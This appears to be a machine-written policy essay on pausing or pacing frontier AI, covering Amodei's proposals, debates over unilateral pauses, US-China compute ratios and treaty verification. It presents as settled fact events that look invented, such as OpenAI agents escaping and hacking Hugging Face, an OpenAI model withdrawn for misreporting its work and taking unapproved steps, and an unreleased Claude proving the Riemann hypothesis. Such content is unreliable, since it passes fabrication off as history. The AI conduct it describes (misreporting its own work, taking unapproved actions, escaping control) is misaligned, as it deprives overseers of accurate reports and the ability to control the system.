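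Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, because Amodei is comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while Lifland is estimating its effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods while the pretraining run waits, so the delay may postpone dangerous AI by less than it sets the company back against its rivals.

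The 14-day wait sounds smaller but might achieve more, because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later.

Outsiders can't easily check what a company does during a delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be an egregious move and that someone inside would expose it. Embedded evaluators could settle this sort of dispute if they could publish what they found.

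### Why companies drop a model

Most companies that abandon an AI project do so for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Ryseff and colleagues at RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers for *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024). The most common cause of failure was that managers and technical staff misunderstood each other about what the project was for. Other projects failed because they lacked the right data or took on a problem that was too hard for AI. These were mostly ordinary businesses applying AI, and frontier developers have other concerns, but a cancelled AI project is by itself poor evidence that a company feared catastrophe.

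OpenAI did give danger as its reason for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, but a model that misreports its own work and takes unapproved steps is also a bad product. Customers would have suffered much of the harm and blamed OpenAI, so the company's share of the harm, *h*, was unusually large. The decision is good evidence that a developer will give up a release when the likely harm would soon hurt its own business. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would give up a popular model that might one day escape everyone's control.

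Some employees think their companies already face that choice. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profits before safety.

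Keeping a model inside the company removes some dangers, such as misuse by criminals, but the model could still escape. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases.

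A company also keeps much of the reward from a model it never sells. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. A company can use such a model to build better ones, or sell what the model produces without selling access to it. If developers stopped releasing their best models but kept training them, AI might advance nearly as fast while the public knew less about what it could do.

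### When the government holds a model back

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from the market. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). In 2026 President Trump also signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order called the arrangement voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

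The withdrawal lasted 19 days and affected only deployment, since Anthropic still had the models. But it shows that a leading AI company can be stopped at short notice, which people often doubt. It is less clear whether officials judged the risk greater than the reward. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on how it tests models, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

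On 29 September, the day after OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei writes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. A company could do all of this without slowing its AI development, although its auditors might find reasons to slow it.

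In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a law that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. That would mean giving up a technology, which neither the June withdrawal nor the Accord involved. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have backed a slower pace partly to avoid a crackdown on terms they didn't set.

Amodei's proposed law falls between the Accord and Sanders's ban. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and would let the government block a dangerous model from release or from use inside the company. It would also extend the waiting period to 60 or 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it further. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.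 He supports the idea but wants a longer wait, and has more confidence in limiting the compute that companies can use for AI research.

### The case for and against stopping alone

Anthropic has long doubted that it should stop on its own. In June 2026 it warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers continued, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). In November Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build AI first, expected great benefits from it, and believed people could build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

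Others think that a company which fears it might kill everyone should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many AI researchers read, named this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and argued against it. Under his definition, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, worried companies should stop, worried employees should quit, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI, whether or not anyone else would join them.

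Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, and his second is a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies. But he thinks the worldwide pause probably won't happen. Much of humanity's chance of surviving would then depend on what he calls Plan C, in which the safety-minded companies get as far ahead as they can. Just before AI becomes truly dangerous, they stop and use their lead to make it safe, waiting to release it until just before the others catch up. He argues that if those companies had already stopped, or their most worried staff had left, the least careful developers would reach dangerous AI first. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument about the United States and China.

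Geoffrey Irving thought Alexander had argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. His *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends a conditional one. One frontier company stops its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research, but resumes training if its pause does not cause others to pause. It moves the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone, and can adapt it as others join.

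A reader who defended Anthropic on LessWrong offered some hypothetical odds that help to show what the condition changes. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company leads the race, but only 60% if a less careful one does. Suppose also that a slowdown by everyone would raise the chance to 95%, and let *f* be the probability that the others follow when the careful company stops. If it stops for good, the chance of a good outcome is

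0.95 × *f* + 0.6 × (1 − *f*)

which is better than 80% only if *f* is above 57%. Under Irving's plan, the company goes back to work if nobody follows. If the lost time reduced the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 78%, stopping would be worthwhile whenever *f* was above 12%. A company could then think it quite unlikely that anyone would follow and still have good reason to try.

Irving acknowledges that his plan would require the company to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies rarely act on such evidence. The plan also needs a deadline that everyone believes. If rivals expect the company to resume in three months whatever they do, they may use those months to catch up.

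Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that Plan C, the fallback, matters because nobody can be sure of getting a worldwide pause, but he disagrees about how calls to stop would affect it. He thinks extreme calls could harm Plan C, but a reasonable campaign would more likely help, because public concern is useful whether or not a global pause happens. He also argues that anyone helping to make something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

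Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) argues that it amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist plan to win the race. In both, a group decides that powerful AI is dangerous, sees itself as the good side, and concludes that it should go faster. Buterin prefers a rule that Alexander used to defend, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because nearly every developer can believe it is more responsible than some rival. If all of them acted on that belief, none would slow down until the very end.

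Alexander replied that people who seek a bargain need not surrender when it fails. He thinks war is evil but would not ask Ukraine to surrender, and he would like a world without nuclear weapons but would not ask one country to disarm while its enemies stayed armed (quoted in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). Pace answers with a story in which Mexican drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

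The comparison with nuclear weapons works only for some of the dangers of AI. A missile can make a country safer by deterring enemies without being fired. Likewise, a second AI developer might protect people from a rival that wanted to dominate them. But if the fear is that nobody can control the system, building another one adds to the danger and gives the builder no defense. Giving up a weapon alone can also be sensible, as when the United States gave up biological weapons while it had another deterrent. A company that stops training has no such substitute, though it can keep selling its existing models.

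### What they disagree about

Some of this dispute is moral. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to help build something that might kill everyone won't be swayed by how rivals would respond. But much of the dispute is about factual questions, and there is still little evidence on any of them.

| What is in dispute | Evidence that favours stopping alone | Evidence that favours staying in the race |
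|---|---|---|
| Whether others would respond | Three rival leaders endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours | They endorsed a slower pace and not a stop |
| Whether a careful company speeds up its rivals | Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field | Several other companies could continue without it |
| Whether a company can make AI safe during a race | Lifland expects this to take many years of slowdown | Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risk very small |
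| Whether the leader would stop in time | Some staff fear that executives will choose profit | OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its launch |

No company has yet tested whether its rivals would follow if it paused. OpenAI's pauses are poor evidence either way, because it planned to resume once it trusted its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. To test this, a company would have to say in advance what it wanted from its rivals and what it would do if they refused.

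Coxon's resignation is better evidence on the narrower question of whether quitting draws attention to the danger. Congress and the press took up his warning within days, and the industry's leaders called for a slower pace soon afterwards. But Amodei gave other reasons for his essay, and OpenAI had paused some training before Coxon left, so the resignation may have affected the timing of the leaders' call more than its content. Alexander could also reply that the public gained one warning while Anthropic lost a worried employee, and that the trade would look worse if hundreds left.

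The result of the calculation above depends heavily on how much a careful company speeds up the race. Suppose rivals hurried less once the careful company had gone, raising the chance of a good outcome without it from 60% to 75%. Stopping for good would then be worthwhile if *f* was above 25%. If it made no difference which company led the race, stopping would not lower the chance of a good outcome, and any chance that others would follow would justify it. Plan C therefore depends on a company being right that it is much safer than its rivals, and every company has an interest in believing this about itself.

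Plan C has a further problem if Lifland is right that safety needs many years, because a lead of a few months over other American companies would be too short. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and resume only if negotiations with China fail. This extends Irving's condition from companies to countries.

### Do calls to slow down serve the leading firms?

Many people distrusted the September appeal because of who made it. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Unlike Altman, Amodei was not worried enough to delay a public share sale, which Anthropic held in November.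 Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing Amodei wants the government to require of everyone.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a related complaint about the second step of the plan. According to Huamani and Chan, he objected that a few powerful companies in one country would agree on standards for everybody and how fast the technology could advance, with a waiver from competition law. Economists would recognise the risk that companies legally allowed to slow down together could also find it easier to keep prices up and newcomers out.

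Amodei defends Anthropic by writing that it has often given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its own interests, but says that at other times it does not.

The proposals are better evidence of Anthropic's motives than anyone's account of those motives. Compulsory testing would suit Anthropic, because a large company can spread the cost over more sales and Anthropic has already built the procedures. A waiting period would not obviously suit it, since the company with the best model loses the most when it can't use that model for research. Amodei also asks for two things that a company mainly seeking shelter from regulation would oppose. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says that obeying an AI law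 should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes.

Even a self-serving proposal can reduce a real danger if someone can enforce it. Karpf's strongest objection to embedded evaluators concerns enforcement. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company have neither advantage. They would also work beside much better-paid people, so many would eventually want jobs at the company they were judging. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

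Amodei has partly addressed this by asking for a law that would require embedded evaluators. Until Congress passes one, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Six companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December. If the companies choose and pay these auditors, the audits will have a similar weakness unless the White House's standards specify who can dismiss an auditor and who can read the report.

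## Could the United States and China hold back together?

A law that slowed every American AI company would still leave Chinese companies free to carry on. Amodei thinks this limits how far the United States can restrain itself. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing AI development was essentially impossible, because autocracies would continue even if democracies held back. By September he thought democracies could slow down, but only by the length of their lead. If American companies slowed by more than that, he warned, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his fear that those projects would take the risks American companies were trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate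 democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

A simple calculation shows why the lead sets the limit. Suppose the American lead is *L* months and China develops AI at a steady speed. If American companies work at a fraction *s* of China's speed, they stay ahead for

*L* / (1 − *s*)

months. With a six-month lead, companies that stop altogether stay ahead for six months. Companies that work at half China's speed stay ahead for 12 months, but do only six months' worth of work in that time. Either way they gain six extra months, exactly as much as the lead.

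*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a study for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the American lead in AI research is only a few months. Most people who want a slowdown think safety requires much more time than that. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

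| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| American lead in AI research, according to Parrack | A few months |
| Extra time that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk | One or two years |
| Slowdown that Lifland thinks safety requires | Many years |

So even by Amodei's own figures, the United States would have to widen its lead or get China to slow down too. Lifland thinks an international agreement will probably be needed because the lead is shorter than the time required, and complains that Amodei's November essay hardly mentions one. But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in August that slowing American releases by even a month "could add significant risk to American leadership", according to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026).

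### Nine times the compute

The calculation assumes that American companies at full speed are no faster than Chinese ones. Parrack disputes this because the United States has far more compute than China, and uses a ratio of nine to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of total compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the ratio was about ten to one and growing.

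The United States has nine times as much compute as China. A leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, presumably because more companies share the American total. The extra compute lets it run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed does grow with the square root of compute, a company needs four times the compute to work twice as fast.

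By that rule, the American company could slow down a great deal without losing any of its lead. It could match its rival's research speed with 29% of its own compute (1 divided by 3.5). If it used twice as much compute as its rival, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43% of its compute left for safety and security.

The United States could also run more AI in its economy and armed forces. Suppose China put 0.5 of its 1 unit into research and the United States put in 0.5 of its 9. China would have 0.5 units left and the United States 8.5, which is 17 times as much.

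Parrack adds that pacing may cause little delay anyway. OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these losses. A slower pace would also give American companies time to protect their work from spies. If China can steal a model's weights, it can remove most of the American lead overnight, however fast American researchers work.

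Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. China might pool its compute when the United States could not, export controls on chips might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

If China pooled all its compute in one project, an American company with a quarter of its own country's compute would have only 2.25 times as much as that project. By the square-root rule, the company's speed advantage would fall from 1.9 times to 1.5 times. The failure of export controls could do even more damage. If China's compute tripled and American compute stayed the same, the leading American company would have about 1.2 times as much as its Chinese counterpart and would lose almost all of its speed advantage. Because nobody can measure the lead precisely, a government that tried to stay two months ahead might also fall behind by accident and discover it too late.

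Another reason for doubt is that the American lead is still only a few months. If American companies did research almost twice as fast, the lead should have been growing. One explanation is that Chinese companies make up the difference by copying. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of restraint between two countries, includes this. The follower's progress in each month is

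own research + *δ* × gap

where the gap is the difference in capability and *δ* is the fraction of it that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan sets *δ* at about 11%. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader.

When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it catches up. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. Both figures are assumptions that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. A country that halts alone may therefore gain more time than its lead suggests, although 12 months is only the lower end of what Amodei wants.

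Gan also finds that a careful leader can make the world less safe if the follower keeps racing. One example is a delay before new models can help with research, which resembles the waiting period that Amodei wants to put into law. The delay reduces the risk from the leader's own AI. But it slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the follower is close enough to catch up. As a result, the total risk to the world rises in this example. Spreading the delay over the whole period would make such a rise less likely.

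### A lead in what?

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei mostly asserts, rather than shows, that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Different countries may lead in cyberattacks, robotics, manufacturing and the number of people who use AI. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained soldiers to field a fleet of drones. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter and lasts beyond the next model release.

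He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet when he writes about China he assumes the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. If they did not obey, China would gain little by building them first.

Bauschard's questions weaken the case for refusing to lose even a month. A model that is slightly better for a few weeks probably wouldn't change the balance of power. But those questions are less persuasive if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, because a short lead could then become a very large one before factories and armies could affect the outcome. Amodei and Parrack both worry about that possibility.

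A large American lead could also provoke the kind of preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman warn about. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort.

### What each side would sign

According to The Patriot Post, the last step of Amodei's plan is an agreement with authoritarian states, which he thinks would have to be highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. He reasons that a country that secretly broke a broad agreement could shift the balance of power.

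The narrowest agreements need hardly any checking. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* treats this agreement as a starting point for further cooperation. Neither country has to inspect the other, since a leader who broke the promise would mainly be giving up his own control. A ban on one dangerous use of AI, such as designing biological weapons, would need more checking. A limit on the speed of development would need still more, since each side could gain by exceeding it.

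A full pause is the most demanding agreement. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause only if it were global, verifiable and included China. A week earlier he had called a pause infeasible. The two positions are compatible if he doubts that the condition can be met. Anthropic had already proposed a similar conditional pause. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, that proposal could work only if both the United States and China took part.

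The United States and China have different reasons to refuse a freeze. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* asks whether Washington would accept one without being able to confirm Beijing's compliance, and whether Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead. Inspections might satisfy the United States, but they would not address China's objection to pausing while behind.

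China's stated policy combines ambition with support for safety rules. A national plan from 2017 aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the government called for AI to remain under human control, and the recent warning in *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion fits that position. The government also opposed exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that keep other countries from developing AI, and a pause that froze an American lead would conflict with that demand.

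Some people in Chinese AI companies distrust the American ones. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published on 13 September, the day after Amodei's appeal. Liu expected AI to match or surpass his own work within a year, but saw no point in slowing down because other companies' models would end his career anyway. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and thought everyone should have cheap and open access to it. Liu doesn't speak for his government. But he and American developers give the same reason for continuing, that others will continue anyway, which suggests that researchers in both countries might stop if they believed everyone else would.

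Amodei's language may make cooperation harder. In a Straits Times letter, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser wrote that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it authoritarian and a "grave danger". The adviser cited a study which found that describing an adversary negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The study didn't look at leaders, so the effect on negotiations is uncertain.

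### Trading pressure for a pause

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It recommends that the United States encourage a deal that restrains both countries by threatening to throttle China's AI development. The most obvious way to throttle it is to restrict the chips and chipmaking machines that China can buy.

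Suppose the Chinese government values winning the race at 100, an equal deal at 50, permanent second place at 20 and losing the race at 0. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, racing is worth 60 and it would refuse even an equal deal. If throttling would reduce its chance to 30%, racing would be worth only 30. It would then accept an equal deal but still refuse permanent second place, so the United States would need both the threat of throttling and an offer of an equal deal.

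The threat also has to be conditional. If China expects the United States to restrict its access to chips regardless of what China does, it gains nothing by signing a deal. This is a problem for Amodei's approach, because he wants stricter export controls and more action against smuggling now, partly to strengthen the United States' negotiating position. Anthropic likewise argues that cooperation with China on safety is most likely if the United States defends its advantage in compute. Defending that advantage may persuade China to negotiate, but if the United States intends to keep it permanently, it has little to offer once talks begin.

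The history of the atomic bomb somewhat supports the view that countries won't agree to stay behind a rival. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its own weapons once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused. The two countries signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

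Throttling could also backfire. It would give China more reason to make its own chips, and once China had them, the threat would no longer work. Chinese leaders might treat severe restrictions as a hostile act, and the government has already objected to this kind of coercion. The Patriot Post points out that Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent compute in other countries, so throttling might reduce China's chances less than the United States expected.

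Lifland instead recommends that the United States pause before negotiations, partly to show China that it is serious. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Under this plan, the United States would make an offer before applying pressure, but it would use up some of its lead before knowing how China would respond.

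Some people in the American AI industry want a deal. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### How inspectors could check

The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons for years because nobody had the right to inspect its laboratories. An agreement on AI could start with the specialised chips that frontier training requires, which are easier to count.

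Gan describes the checks in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare all its compute, and inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres. Training would take place only in audited data centres, and researchers would have to make their work transparent. Inspectors could also compare each declaration with the factories' sales records to see how many chips were missing from it.

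An agreement would also need to limit the size of training runs. Suppose it banned any run of more than 10²⁷ operations. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A hidden data centre with 100,000 of these chips would reach the limit in about 290 days, while one with 10,000 would need almost eight years. Inspectors could therefore miss a few thousand chips without much danger, and they would be unlikely to miss 100,000 because those would use more than 100 megawatts of electricity.

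The threshold would not stay safe for long. If better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, the 10,000 hidden chips could train it in about 290 days. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would affect more companies and universities that posed no threat.

Inspectors would also have to work out how declared chips were being used, because a data centre can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. Software that records how the chips are used could help, but a government might fear that the records would reveal its military work or its companies' secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's own model counts only the resources that monitoring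 uses and leaves out this security risk, which may be the biggest drawback of monitoring.

### Why a pause may get harder to keep

Inspectors have to detect a violation early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose they have a 10% chance of discovering a secret project in any month. They have a 72% chance of finding it in time if it needs 12 months to succeed, but only a 47% chance if it needs six. To get back to 72% for the six-month project, they would need a 19% chance each month, which would require much more intrusive or expensive monitoring.

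Gan's model can be used to calculate how long the country that is behind would need to catch up if it cheated during a pause. In the model, both countries stop improving their AI but continue to acquire chips, and compute doubles every six months. The gap between them stays the same, but the later the follower cheats, the faster it can close the gap, because it has more compute. It would need 12 months if it cheated at the start of the pause and 5.74 months if it cheated after two years.

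As the countries have less time to respond to cheating, they need more monitoring to deter it. Each country will keep to the agreement only while its gains from cooperating are at least as large as the cost of that monitoring. In Gan's example, the cost starts to exceed the gains 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower could catch up in 6.89 months.

| Conditions in Gan's example | How long a pause can last |
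|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

Safety research helps because it makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. But all of these pauses are much shorter than the five years in Plan A. Gan's figures describe an invented scenario, so we can't conclude from them that a real pause would fail after 19 months. They do show that an agreement that works at first may stop working even if nobody cheats and neither country changes its mind.

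The model assumes that compute keeps growing. If the follower's compute stopped growing, the catch-up time would stop shrinking, and a limit on new chips would have that effect. But such a limit would be much harder to agree on, because it would restrain ordinary commercial AI and hurt the companies that make and buy chips.

The model also conflicts with Salib's argument. China wants a deal that lets it become America's equal, but equality makes cheating harder to respond to. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The terms China is most likely to sign may be the hardest to enforce. If the two countries were equally capable, an agreement could last only if a cheater needed a fairly long lead to gain a decisive advantage.

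Delaying an agreement causes similar problems. Inspection is practical today because frontier training takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, by Peter Barnett's estimate. Each year, factories make more chips that inspectors would have to trace, and better algorithms reduce the number that a secret project needs. If China makes more of its own chips, the United States will know less about how many China has. Once a dangerous model exists, a country can hide a copy on a few disks and run it on a few chips, so counting chips will no longer reveal much.

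These changes are a good reason to start registering chips soon, even before governments agree on any limit. Political support for a limit may be growing in the meantime. AI leaders who thought a slowdown was impossible in January were asking for one by September, after the OpenAI agents had escaped. But governments may agree to a limit only once the danger is obvious, and by then it may be too late to verify compliance.

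### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

People who hope for an agreement often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons despite their hostility. Gan adds that rivals have cooperated to protect the ozone layer, and that cooperation is easier when the parties are few and share a large stake. AI resembles nuclear weapons in both ways but differs in others that matter for a treaty.

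| Condition | Nuclear weapons in the Cold War | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Satellites could count missile silos and bombers | Data centres are visible, but their work is not |
| Number of actors | Two countries had almost all the warheads | Two countries lead, with several companies in each |
| Civilian value | None for a warhead | Very high for the same chips and models |
| Speed of breakout | Years to change the balance | 12 months or less in Gan's example |
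| Benefit from cheating | Small while both sides could retaliate | Possibly decisive |

AI systems are easy to hide, but that doesn't rule out a treaty. Nuclear warheads are easy to hide too, so the early arms treaties limited missile silos and submarines, which each side could count from space. An AI treaty could limit data centres and chip factories in the same way, though this would be harder because data centres have many uses besides AI, while silos are only used for missiles.

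The small number of actors makes an agreement easier. The United States and China together have about nine-tenths of the world's compute, according to RAND, and each government can control the companies on its territory. If training became cheaper, more countries would have to join, and companies could move to those that refused.

AI's civilian value is a more serious difference. The Patriot Post notes that a nuclear warhead is only a weapon, while the same AI system can have peaceful and military uses. The United States and the Soviet Union lost no trade or medicine when they gave up missiles. In an AI pause, both countries would give up some of the growth and cures they expect from better models, so each would have a reason to leave the agreement even if it trusted the other. They would lose less by pacing, because companies could keep selling and improving applications of their existing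 models.

An AI treaty would differ from nuclear treaties most in how fast a country could break out and how much it could gain by cheating. A 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. A country that hid 100 more would have exceeded the limit by about 6%, and its rival could still have destroyed it in return. A country that secretly restarted AI development might gain far more, if its AI helped to build better AI and its lead kept growing. So an AI treaty would need faster and more reliable inspections than the nuclear treaties did.

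That comparison assumes that a government that cheated could control what it built. A hidden warhead poses little threat to its owner, but a secret AI project might kill the people who started it. The more both governments believe this, the less they expect to gain by cheating and the less inspection they need, as in the assurance game. If only one believes it, that government has to fear that the other will cheat because it sees only the reward.

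Chinese officials may not find the Cold War an encouraging example. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation in which its author reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."
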